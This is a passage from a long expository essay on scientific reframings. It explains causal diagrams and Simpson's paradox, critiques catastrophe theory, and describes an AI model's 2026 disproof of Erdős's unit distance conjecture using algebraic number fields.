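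The do-operator expresses such an intervention. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome *y* if someone sets the treatment to *x*. To find it, delete every arrow that points to the treatment. In the product above, this removes the factor P(treatment | size) and keeps the other two. Compare what observation and intervention give, with *z* for the size of the stone:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

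P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Both are averages over small and large stones. The first weights the groups as they occurred among patients who had that treatment, and the second as they occur among all patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49:

| | Small stones | Large stones | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 0.51 × 93.1% | 0.49 × 73.0% | about 83% |
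| Puncture method | 0.51 × 86.7% | 0.49 × 68.8% | about 78% |

By coincidence, adjustment almost exactly swaps the original figures. Open surgery did better in both groups, so it must come out ahead now that both treatments have the same weights. Pearl states this generally as a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, unless the action changes the sizes of the groups.

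Pearl thinks this theorem also explains why people find the reversal so surprising. They take the table to show what the treatments do, and a treatment that does not affect the size of the stones cannot be better for each group and worse overall. The philosophers Dong, Cai and Zhao find it somewhat ad hoc to insist that a genuine Simpson's paradox must be causal. That seems a fair complaint about the definition, but it does not change which row a patient should use.

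### What to adjust for

Stone size is a confounder here because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. In general, whether adjustment works depends on the paths in the diagram, which can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, A and C are usually correlated, and adjusting for B removes the correlation. If both arrows point to the middle variable, as in A → B ← C, then B is a collider. This path creates no correlation between A and C, but adjusting for B creates one.

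Two coin tosses show why. They are independent, so knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the other. But among cases with at least one tail, the second coin must be tails if the first is heads, and is equally likely to be heads or tails if the first is tails.

A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable we adjust for, or a collider that we leave alone, along with everything it influences. Pearl's back-door rule then says that a set of variables is sufficient for adjustment if

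- none of them is an effect of the treatment
- together they block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

For the kidney stones, the only such path is treatment ← size → success, provided that nothing else influenced both treatment and success. If healthier patients were more likely to get one of the treatments and also recovered better, a second path would remain open and the rates of 83% and 78% would be wrong.

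The same numbers can be given a different story, as Pearl does with a similar example. The treatments are now two drugs, A and B, and the rows separate patients with low blood pressure after treatment from those with high blood pressure. A has the figures for open surgery and B those for the puncture method. Blood pressure after treatment cannot have influenced the choice of drug, so the arrow runs from treatment to blood pressure. B produced low blood pressure in 270 of 350 patients and A in 87 of 350, and patients with low blood pressure recovered more often. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove this benefit from the comparison. If nothing else influenced both the choice of drug and recovery, the combined figures are right and B is the better drug, with a recovery rate of 83% against 78% for A.

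Nor is it always safe to adjust for anything that came before the treatment. Pearl's example, as Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, describes it, concerns seat belts in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Attitudes to social norms influence both smoking and seat-belt use, and attitudes to safety and health influence both seat-belt use and lung cancer. This gives the path

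smoking ← norms → seat belts ← caution → cancer

Seat-belt use is a collider, so adjusting for it opens a blocked path. Imbens, an economist, agrees with the reasoning but doubts the diagram, because cautious people presumably smoke less too. Adding an arrow from caution to smoking leaves a bias whether or not one adjusts for seat-belt use. He cites calculations by Peng Ding and Luke Miratrix suggesting that adjusting may then give the smaller bias.

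### The birth-weight paradox

Colliders helped to explain a puzzle about infant deaths. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely than others to die in their first few weeks, but Jacob Yerushalmy found that among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. This finding made some people doubt that smoking was harmful, according to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that above about 3,000 grams, the smokers' babies again do worse.

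Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues explained the paradox with a diagram in which low birth weight is a collider. Smoking causes it, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which are much more dangerous. Tyler VanderWeele explains the idea in a passage quoted in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably why the baby is small. If she didn't, there must be some other cause, and it may well be worse.

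An invented example shows that this is enough to produce the paradox. Smokers have 10,000 babies and non-smokers have 10,000. In each group, 100 babies have a serious defect. All 100 are small, and 30% of them die. Among the other babies, smoking raises the number who are small from 200 to 900. Small babies without a defect have a 2% risk of dying, and babies of normal weight a 1% risk.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
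|---|---|---|
| Small babies | 1,000 | 300 |
| Deaths among them | 48 (4.8%) | 34 (11.3%) |
| Deaths among normal-weight babies | 90 | 97 |
| All deaths | 138 | 131 |

In this example, smoking protects no babies and causes seven extra deaths. Yet smokers' small babies die at less than half the rate of nonsmokers' small babies, because smokers have many more small babies but the same number with defects.

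A diagram shows that a bias like this is possible, but not how large it is. Studies of some diseases find that obese patients live longer than thinner ones, and several researchers have attributed that to collider bias too. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* cites calculations by Matthew Sperrin and colleagues, who found the bias too small to account for the large differences in the data.

*Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* notes that the death rates cross in the same way when researchers compare twins with single babies, or older mothers with younger ones. Some researchers therefore blame the practice of dividing deaths by births instead of a collider. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* explains that the crossing disappears when they divide by all the fetuses still at risk at each stage of pregnancy. Researchers are still working on related cases.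 *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* examines preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that appears to protect babies when researchers adjust for early birth.

### The front-door rule

The back-door rule fails if nobody has measured the confounder. Pearl showed that researchers can sometimes still calculate the effect by using a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome. In his hypothetical example, an unknown gene makes people both crave nicotine and develop lung cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs.

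Suppose, with invented figures, that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Their cancer rates are:

| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% |

Overall, 19% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers get cancer, but some of this difference is due to the gene. We can separate the two in steps. No open back-door path connects smoking and tar, so smoking really does raise the share of people with tar from 10% to 90%. Next comes the effect of tar on cancer. The gene confounds it only through smoking, so adjusting for smoking is enough. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the cancer rate is 16% with tar and 6% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would therefore be

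0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6% = 15%

and if nobody did, it would be

0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 6% = 7%

Smoking is responsible for 8 of the 16 percentage points. In general,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

where the first sum runs over the values *z* of the intermediate variable and the second over all values *x′* of the cause.

This result is remarkable because the gene appears nowhere in the formula. Critics doubt that the rule is often useful. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote in 1995 that situations where one could confidently assume such a diagram "seem likely to be exceptional". The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might also affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a polluted workplace could cause both tar and cancer. Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie replied that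 they did not disagree with Freedman about this example and would defer to cancer specialists. Imbens thinks this concedes too much, because if nobody will defend the favourite example, there are probably few good ones. He knew of no economics study that explicitly used the rule convincingly. One often-cited paper about job training states that the assumptions do not hold there.

### Where the arrows come from

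All these calculations begin with a diagram that somebody has drawn. Pearl acknowledges that researchers usually cannot test its assumptions without an experiment. Freedman welcomed the gain in clarity but said the next step had to be validation. Philip Dawid, another commentator, warned that Pearl might seem to suggest that constructing the diagram was unimportant, because he said little about how to do it.

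The strongest assumptions in a causal diagram are the arrows it leaves out. Pearl's opening example is a farm where growers fumigate the soil to control eelworms, which damage oats. They choose which plots to fumigate partly according to last year's eelworm population. Nobody counted those eelworms or the birds that eat them, but Pearl derives a formula for the total effect of fumigation on the crop using eelworm counts from three other times. Imbens proposes two more arrows, because birds might eat the seeds and fumigation might change the birds' food supply. The arrow from birds to crop is enough to make the formula invalid. It opens a back-door path from fumigation through last year's eelworms and the birds to the crop, and none of the measured variables can block it. Imbens says that it is easy to think of a reason for an arrow and hard to convince an audience that the arrow should be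 absent.

Pearl answers that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on causal assumptions, and that a diagram makes them explicit. The farm example illustrates both Pearl's point and Imbens's. Imbens could state his objection precisely by naming the missing arrow, and anyone who accepts the rules can see how it undermines the conclusion. But a diagram helps people criticise a model more than it helps them find a correct one.

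Data cannot always show which diagram is correct, either. The kidney-stone and blood-pressure diagrams differ in the direction of one arrow, and because each connects every pair of variables, both can fit any table of counts. Other diagrams do produce distinctive patterns in the data. If two variables are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same value of a third, the third is probably a collider. Computer scientists have also found that if one variable is a linear function of the other plus independent noise, the data can reveal which is the cause, unless the variables and the noise all follow bell curves. These methods replace assumptions about particular arrows with more general ones, such as the assumption that influences do not happen to cancel out exactly.

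Pearl suggests a game for checking the rules. One player programs a simulation that produces a Simpson reversal and describes the story behind it. The other draws a diagram and predicts which table is right, and a simulated randomised trial shows whether the prediction is correct. The game independently tests the reasoning from diagram to answer, but it cannot test whether a diagram describes real patients. Checking that requires knowledge of the subject or an actual experiment.

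### The dispute with potential outcomes

Many economists and statisticians use a different notation, which Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s from Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments. In this potential-outcomes framework, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with open surgery and Y(0) with the puncture method, and we see only one of them. The average effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). We can calculate it by adjusting for stone size if, among patients with stones of the same size, treatment is independent of both potential outcomes. The formula is the same as before, so the success rates are again 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture method.

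The two sides disagree about which notation makes the assumptions easier to judge. Pearl and Mackenzie call it "quite a cognitive nightmare" to decide whether people's education is independent of the salaries they would earn with and without it. Imbens answers that economists have thought this way for decades, because they model people as choosing college by comparing those two salaries. Larkin and Simon's point about diagrams applies to both, since each is easy for people who have learned its procedures.

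Imbens's best example is a result that he and Joshua Angrist published in 1994. Suppose that a trial offers a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients. Some refuse it, and some patients in the other half get it elsewhere, so 70% of the first group and 20% of the second take it. In the first group 50% recover, compared with 40% in the second. Assume that the offer affects recovery only through the drug and deters no one from taking it. Then 50% of patients take the drug only if offered it, and they account for the whole difference of 10 percentage points in recovery. The drug must have raised their recovery rate by 10/50, or 20 percentage points.

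The assumption that the offer puts nobody off is called monotonicity, and ordinary causal diagrams have no natural way to show it. An arrow shows that one variable influences another, but not whether it pushes everyone the same way. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replies that his framework includes potential outcomes, so he can write monotonicity in the same symbols. This answers the charge that his framework cannot express the assumption, though it does so with symbols rather than with the diagram. Pearl and Mackenzie concede that this method yields causal information beyond what the rules for the do-operator provide.

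Supply and demand pose a similar difficulty. Price and quantity are determined together, where the two curves cross, but a standard causal diagram cannot contain a loop. When Imbens tried to draw this, his diagram had arrows coming from whole functions, and the usual rules do not apply to such arrows.

Pearl and Imbens also disagree about what can count as a cause. Imbens does not know what do(obesity = x) means, because diet, exercise and surgery may affect a person's risk of death differently even if they lead to the same weight. Pearl takes it to mean a hypothetical change to obesity alone. He thinks requiring every cause to be a possible treatment stifles ordinary science, since people would have to debate whether earthquakes can cause damage. Imbens's requirement seems reasonable for policy, because a government has to choose a particular measure. It is less compelling when the aim is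 to understand what happened.

Imbens's most practical complaint is that books on causal diagrams rely on toy models and contain no substantial empirical examples. He and Rubin had already asked for convincing applications in 1995. Pearl admits there is "much truth" in the complaint but blames economists, whose teachers warned them against graphs. He contrasts them with epidemiologists, for whom diagrams became "a second language". Epidemiology shows that diagrams can be useful in practice, though the birth-weight paradox suggests that part of their use there is to expose misleading comparisons, which is easier than measuring an effect. AI researchers have since used causal diagrams to analyse the incentives of AI systems.

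### Results with and without the graphs

Several of the main results did not need diagrams. James Robins, an epidemiologist, published a general form of the adjustment formula in 1986, using trees of possible events. Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin stated the condition for adjustment in terms of potential outcomes in 1983. Joseph Berkson described the collider effect in 1946, and VanderWeele's explanation of the birth-weight paradox can be given in words alone. Angrist and Imbens found their result because they thought in potential outcomes. A doctor who understood that large stones are harder to treat could have chosen the right kidney-stone table without any theory.

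Diagrams help more when several variables are involved. Epidemiologists traditionally identified confounders by checking each variable against a list of criteria. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) used diagrams to reveal previously unnoticed faults in those criteria when there are several possible confounders. Diagrams also show things that are hard to see in equations. Stephen Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes had heard many statistically trained people deny that two independent variables X and Y become dependent once one knows Z = aX + bY + noise. In a diagram, arrows from X and Y meet at Z, and anyone who knows the rule for colliders can see that X and Y become dependent. The equation contains the same information, but the reader has to do a calculation.

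The front-door formula is the clearest example of a result that came from the graphical approach. Pearl derived it from three rules for adding and removing do-operators, each of which depends on whether certain paths are blocked. Robins called the rules "remarkable and path-breaking" and said that they went far beyond his own results. His praise is significant because he had worked on the same problem with a different method and had criticised other parts of Pearl's theory. Pearl did not know in 1995 whether the rules were enough to find every effect that a diagram allows one to calculate, but two groups proved in 2006 that they are.

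These rules let a computer carry out a difficult search, which helps more as the number of variables grows. Imbens accepts that few economists could do the same work with potential outcomes, but says they rarely need to because they look for situations simple enough to fit a few well-understood designs. Adding variables to a graph also means having to justify more missing arrows. *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, a blog post, therefore seems right to recommend graphs for understanding the roles of different variables without insisting that every causal problem be expressed as a graph.

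## Catastrophe theory, and what separated it from the successes

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics about how smooth changes can produce sudden ones. It is well known partly because it largely failed, unlike Feynman diagrams, the gluon formulas, étale cohomology and causal diagrams, which are well known because they worked. The French mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s and set it out in a book in 1972. Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick named it and applied it to subjects as different as heartbeats and wars.

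In 1977 an announcement of one of Zeeman's lectures called catastrophe theory the most important development in mathematics since calculus, according to a review by Stephen Smale reproduced in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*. The historian David Aubin writes that the theory rode "a wave of hype and enthusiasm" in the mid-1970s and died out in bitter controversies by the end of the decade (quoted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors*, 2014).

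### How a smooth change produces a jump

Thom's theory concerns systems that settle where some quantity is as small as possible, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Let *x* be the state of the system and V the quantity, and suppose that two outside conditions, *a* and *b*, alter the shape of V:

V = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx

The system can rest only where V has zero slope, which means that

x³ + ax + b = 0

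If *a* is positive, this equation has exactly one solution for every *b*, and *x* changes smoothly as *b* does. If *a* is negative, V can have two valleys with a hill between them, and the equation then has three solutions. The system can stay in either valley, but the slightest push moves it off the hilltop.

Take *a* = −3. When *b* is 0, the valleys are at about 1.73 and −1.73 and the hilltop is at 0. A valley disappears when it merges with the hill. At that moment x³ − 3x + b has zero slope too, so 3x² − 3 = 0 and *x* is 1 or −1. Putting these values back into the equation gives *b* = 2 and *b* = −2. Now suppose someone slowly raises *b* from −3 to 3 and then lowers it again:

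| b | x while b rises | x while b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| −2 | 2.00 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 |
| −1 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| 2 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

The jump happens at *b* = 2 when *b* is rising and at *b* = −2 when it is falling, a dependence on history called hysteresis. The system also never rests between −1 and 1. For other negative values of *a*, the jumps come where 4a³ + 27b² = 0, a condition derived in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (Robbin, 2013). On a graph of *a* against *b*, this curve has two branches that meet at a sharp point, or cusp, where *a* and *b* are both zero. If *a* falls from positive to negative while *b* stays close to zero, a tiny difference in *b* decides which valley the system ends up in.

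Thom's theorem gives this formula much wider importance. Near a resting point, almost any smooth V that depends on two outside conditions takes one of three standard forms once its scales are smoothly stretched and bent. One form has no jumps, another is the fold, in which a valley merges with a hill and both vanish, and the third is the cusp. With up to four outside conditions, there are only seven kinds of jump. A scientist who knew only that something settles to a minimum under two influences could therefore sketch how it might jump without knowing its equations.

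### Dogs and prisoners

Zeeman's best-known example is aggression in dogs. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had proposed that a dog's rage shows in how far it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and its fear in how far it flattens its ears. In *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, Zeeman used rage and fear as the outside conditions and let *x* range from retreat to attack. In the equation, *b* depends on which emotion is stronger, and *a* becomes more negative as both increase.

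A dog that is both angry and frightened may attack or flee, but is unlikely to do anything in between. According to the model, an attacking dog that becomes steadily more frightened will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee. A cowering dog that becomes angrier will suddenly attack, but at a different combination of anger and fear from the one that makes the attacking dog flee.

Zeeman used the same picture for arguments, self-pity and wars. He also applied it to fish defending a nest, where it gives a more definite prediction. A fish fleeing an intruder should turn to fight only when it is quite close to the nest, while a fish chasing an intruder should give up only when it is farther away.

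Zeeman conceded that these models were only "phenomenological" and could not yet explain the behaviour. To explain it, he would have to say what a dog minimises and what keeps it at the minimum. He could answer both questions for a toy he had built from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. The disc settles where the bands store the least energy, so if someone slowly moves the free end of one band, the disc suddenly swings round at certain points. He suggested that the answer for dogs lay in networks of neurons in the midbrain. But he pointed out that brain activity includes repeating rhythms, and Thom's theorem covers only systems that come to rest.

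The theory got closer to real data in *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), a study by Zeeman and several colleagues that the Directorate of Psychological Services issued in London. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how Zeeman modelled events at Gartree Prison in 1972, with alienation and tension as the outside conditions. He measured alienation by adding punishments and segregation, and tension by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He interpreted the scatter of data points as lying on two cusp surfaces.

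Nothing in Thom's theorem justifies these sums. For example, a prisoner who asks to see a welfare officer may be tense, or may have found a way to relieve tension. Choosing different sums would have moved the points and shifted any cusp seen in them.

### The critics and the replies

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications of catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) used a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as its main example. Sussmann and Zahler argued that such models only restate that sudden changes occur, rest on ambiguous or far-fetched assumptions, and use no deep mathematics. They also argued that simpler and better tools existed, and that Thom's theorem was of no use to people who wanted to apply it.

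The complaint about the theorem seems largely right. The theorem allows any smooth stretching of the scales, so it can't be used to work out how much tension starts a riot or which measurements count as tension.

The charge that the models only restate the facts is less fair, since the cusp also implies hysteresis, which can be tested for. But Zeeman did not always require hysteresis. He treated the boiling of water as a cusp, although water normally boils and steam condenses at the same temperature and pressure. To make the model fit, he changed the rule for when the jump happens. There are good physical grounds for this, and in special circumstances water can be heated past its boiling point without boiling, as the original rule would suggest. Nobody had comparable grounds for choosing a rule for prisoners, so a riot model could have been made to fit whether or not hysteresis was found.

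Rosser lists several mathematical faults as well. Many of the modelled systems had no known quantity V to minimise. Some models used time as one of the outside conditions, which the theory does not allow. The seven standard catastrophes are only a few of the ways a system can change abruptly.

Supporters replied quickly. *Nature* printed several letters, including *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977) by Berry, a physicist who had applied Thom's theorem to waves. Poston wrote in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978) that the letters had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the critique, and that Zahler's answer to them contained some new ones. Such errors would not show that the criticized models were sound, however.

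One of the critics' objections has become less convincing. Zeeman had modelled a stock market with two kinds of trader: investors who buy shares they consider underpriced and speculators who follow trends. If there are few speculators, prices change smoothly, but if there are many, a small fall in demand can turn a boom into a crash. Zahler and Sussmann called this unscientific because the speculators did not have rational expectations, which economists at the time liked to assume. Economists became more willing to drop that assumption after American share prices fell 22% in one day in October 1987. Rosser reports that models with several kinds of trader are now common and increasingly cite Zeeman. However, few of them use catastrophe theory explicitly.

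Rosser also answers some other objections. A system with no true V may have another quantity that always falls as the system settles, and this may be enough. Thom thought a model involving time could form part of a larger system that met the theorem's conditions, but Rosser admits this is very hard to check in practice. Sussmann and Zahler had complained that one can fit some surface to any set of points, and Rosser replies that this objection would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model.

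Researchers did develop proper statistical methods for fitting a cusp. In 1986, Edwin Fischer and Werner Jammernegg applied them to American data from 1957 to 1983 and placed the cusp point where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7%. But Rosser finds most of the criticism of the Gartree study valid.

The dispute also divided the theory's two main advocates. In 1983 Thom wrote that the main criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He had always been more interested in the theory for understanding and classifying changes of form. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* also grants that the practical results are limited and defends the theory for its philosophical implications. This may be a reasonable defence of Thom, but it gives up much of Zeeman's hope for a "mathematical language for the hitherto 'inexact' sciences".

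### What survived

Catastrophe theory works well in optics, where physics supplies the quantity V. Slightly shifting a light ray's path leaves its travel time almost unchanged, so travel time can serve as V. Let *x* be the point where a ray leaves a lens, and let *a* and *b* describe a position beyond it. For any fixed *x*, the equation x³ + ax + b = 0 describes a straight line, the path of one ray. Robbin shows that all these lines touch the cusp curve. The rays crowd together there and form a bright edge called a caustic. Three rays reach each point inside the cusp, and one reaches each point outside it.

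Christiaan Huygens had studied such cusps in the 17th century, and Hassler Whitney had identified the fold and the cusp as the stable forms for maps between surfaces in 1955. Thom's theorem explains why small changes don't remove the cusp. Robbin draws one set of rays that breaks the law of refraction and another that obeys it, and both form the same kind of cusp. This stability is useful to know about when studying lenses, since real ones are never perfect, but it also means that we can infer very little from a cusp about the law that produced it.

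Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that the theory could be useful in physics and engineering, such as in structural mechanics, where known laws lead to models with definite numbers. One of Zeeman's examples is a beam under compression that suddenly buckles the other way as the load on it increases.

Ecologists who study sudden transitions also kept some of the theory. In 1986, Carl Walters used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to look for the largest catch that would not collapse the population. Rosser thinks this refutes the view that catastrophe theory had no practical applications, though a fishery that had followed Walters's advice would be better evidence. Florian Wagener's 2003 model of lake pollution uses a condition from Thom's book without mentioning catastrophe theory. Rosser suspects that people avoid the name because of its reputation. Economists also often use models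 with several resting points, and many of these models produce jumps without meeting the theory's strict conditions.

Some social scientists still fit cusps to data on, for example, cheating by students and absence among firefighters. In a student thesis, *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, Cernevicius (2022) rightly objects that many of these studies compare the cusp only with a straight line. If the data are steep, the cusp will nearly always fit better than the line, even if nothing jumps. Testing what is special about the cusp requires comparing it with a curve that can be just as steep but has no hysteresis, such as an S-shaped curve.

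### The five cases compared

| | Feynman diagrams | Gluon formulas | Étale cohomology | Causal diagrams | Catastrophe theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known results it reproduced | Schwinger's and Slotnick's | Sums of diagrams for a few gluons | Ordinary cohomology over the complex numbers | The adjustment formula | Caustics and the boiling of liquids, but no calculations about people |
| What it newly allowed | Practical high-order corrections and Dyson's general argument | Amplitudes for any number of gluons | Lefschetz's theorem over finite fields | The front-door formula and automatic searches | A classification of jumps |
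| Independent check | Measurements and Schwinger's theory | Proof | Proof | Proof of the rules, experiments for a particular diagram | Proof of Thom's theorem, little for the social models |
| Rival route | Schwinger and Tomonaga, for the first corrections | Adding up diagrams, if there are few gluons | Dwork, for rationality | Potential outcomes, for adjustment | Simpler models with several resting points |
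| Who resisted | Bohr, Dirac and Teller, among others | No prominent opponents | Serre at first, and readers who found categories empty | Many economists and statisticians | Zahler, Sussmann and others |
| How long acceptance took | A few years | Little time once there was a proof | About six years, from the idea to a working theory | Still incomplete in economics after more than 20 years | Fashionable within a few years, discredited by about 1980 |

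The last two rows are a poor guide to which ideas were good. Feynman's audience at Pocono received his diagrams less warmly than the public first received catastrophe theory. Catastrophe theory failed even though Bernard Malgrange and John Mather had rigorously proved Thom's theorem in the 1960s.

The more important difference is that the successful representations could be checked against existing mathematics for the same problem. Physicists already had exact rules for electrons and gluons, and number theorists could count the solutions of equations. Wherever the old and new forms both gave an answer, the answers had to agree. Nobody had a way to calculate when dogs attack or prisoners riot, so Zeeman's models could be checked only against the observation that such things happen suddenly.

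Causal diagrams are the success that most resembles catastrophe theory. Someone has to choose the arrows, just as Zeeman had to decide what counted as tension, and no theorem can show that the choice is right. But a causal diagram implies claims definite enough for a critic or a randomised trial to contradict, which Zeeman's social models rarely did.

The successes also helped in different ways, so they need different checks. Feynman diagrams and the gluon formulas mainly saved labour. One can check a representation of that kind by comparing its results with the old method's on a problem small enough to solve both ways.

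Étale cohomology supplied the object missing from Weil's strategy. There was no older version to compare it with over finite fields, so mathematicians had to prove that it had the required properties. The do-operator let researchers express questions about interventions. This kind of help is the hardest to check, because researchers can use a consistent notation to ask about the wrong thing. Imbens's doubts about what it means to "set" someone's obesity are an example.

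Zeeman's social models provided little of this help. People could already ask why a frightened dog suddenly attacks, but they lacked a quantity that the dog minimises. The theory assumed that such a quantity existed without identifying it.

### What famous cases cannot show

Five selected cases cannot show how often reframings succeed. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 reframings and 20 work, a success rate of 2%. If ten of the successes and one of the failures become famous, ten of the eleven famous reframings will have worked. The same eleven could have become famous if scientists had proposed only 40 reframings and 20 had worked, a success rate of 50%.

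Fame is also a collider, the term in causal diagrams for a variable with more than one cause. A reframing can become famous because it works or because it has a gifted advocate, and Robbin quotes a description of Zeeman as "a tireless and eloquent expositor". Even if good advocacy is unrelated to whether an idea works, the famous ideas that failed will tend to have had better advocates than the famous ones that succeeded, so someone who studied only famous ideas might wrongly conclude that an eloquent advocate is a sign that an idea will fail.

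People can select failures too, so a list of supposed fads gives no better estimate of the success rate than a list of triumphs. In the 1990s the science writer John Horgan grouped catastrophe theory with cybernetics, chaos theory and complexity theory, and used catastrophe theory's bad reputation to argue that chaos and complexity were also fads. Rosser objects that even catastrophe theory did not deserve to lose so much of its reputation.

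The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn what successful reframings have in common. All four successes reproduced known results, but so did catastrophe theory in physics, and many forgotten proposals may have too. To find out whether this feature predicts success, or to do more than guess at the success rate, someone would have to collect reframings from the time they were first proposed, including those nobody took up, and track what became of them.

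Even then, the answer would depend on when one looked and what one counted. Grothendieck had the idea for étale cohomology in 1958, but the last of Weil's conjectures remained unproved until 1973. Catastrophe theory would probably have passed as a success in 1976 and as a failure in 1980. Today it counts as a success for its account of caustics, but not for its account of prison riots.

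## The unit distance problem and other translations found by AI

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a suitably spaced square grid comes close to the maximum. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with constructions from algebraic number theory, a field that studies extensions of the whole numbers. This is the clearest case of an AI solving a stuck problem by moving it into another field, because mathematicians have since explained every step of the proof and described how they had missed it.

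OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Lijie Chen gave it the problem, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the whole process seems to have taken a single attempt, and adds that we hear less about the hundreds of problems the model was given and didn't solve.

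### Grid points as Gaussian integers

Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line have 8 pairs at that distance, and nine points in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing have 12. A large grid with this spacing has about two such pairs per point. Erdős got more pairs per point with a finer grid, in which the points one unit apart are not next to each other.

To find a good spacing, treat the point with coordinates (a, b) as the number a + bi, where *i* is the square root of −1. Such numbers are called Gaussian integers when *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The squared distance of a + bi from zero is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi), so counting points at a given distance becomes a problem about factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives

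(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both results are √65 from zero. The other choices of factor and quarter turns of each result bring the total to 16 Gaussian integers at that distance. In a large grid with spacing 1/√65, nearly every point has 16 others exactly one unit away, so there are about eight unit-distance pairs per point.

The next primes that split like this are 17 and 29, and including each one doubles the count again. But the grid must be wider than the distance, so each doubling multiplies the number of points needed by a larger prime than the last. Erdős obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

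### Why larger number fields give more unit distances

The OpenAI model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from much larger systems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) shortens the model's argument to a few pages.

The numbers a + b√2, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, show how such a system produces points. On a line, these numbers get arbitrarily close together. For example, 7 − 5√2 is about −0.07, which is close to 0. Each number has a partner in which √2 has the opposite sign, so the partner of 7 − 5√2 is 7 + 5√2, about 14.07. If we use each number as a horizontal coordinate and its partner as the vertical one, the points form a slanted grid, or lattice. The points stay apart because the product of the two coordinates is a² − 2b², a whole number that is zero only if *a* and *b* are both zero, so the coordinates of a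 nonzero point cannot both be less than 1 in size. If we keep only the points inside a square and ignore their vertical coordinates, we get a finite set on the line. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls such a set the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional grid.

The number fields in the proof also contain *i*, so each coordinate is a complex number, which is a point in a plane. In a field of degree 2*f*, it takes 2*f* fractions to specify a number, and each number has *f* of these complex coordinates. The construction keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within a certain distance of a centre, and plots only the first coordinate of each.

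Suppose the lattice contains a number *u* that has size 1 in every coordinate. Adding *u* to a point moves it exactly one unit in the plane we draw and in each hidden plane. Unless the point was near the edge of the region, it lands on another point of the set. More numbers like *u* therefore mean more unit distances.

Dividing a number by its mirror image, in which *i* has the opposite sign, always gives a number of size 1. The prime 101 equals (10 + i)(10 − i), and

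(10 + i)/(10 − i) = (99 + 20i)/101

Among the Gaussian integers, 101 has only this one pair of prime factors. In suitable larger fields it splits into *f* pairs, and we can choose one factor from each pair independently. This gives 2ᶠ combinations, or (k + 1)ᶠ if we take *k* factors from each pair. Erdős had to use larger and larger primes to get more combinations, but here we keep the same prime and enlarge the field.

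Not every combination of factors corresponds to a number in the field. Mathematicians sort the combinations into classes, and comparing two from the same class yields a number of size 1. There are at most Cᶠ classes for some constant *C*, so a large enough *k* gives many such numbers.

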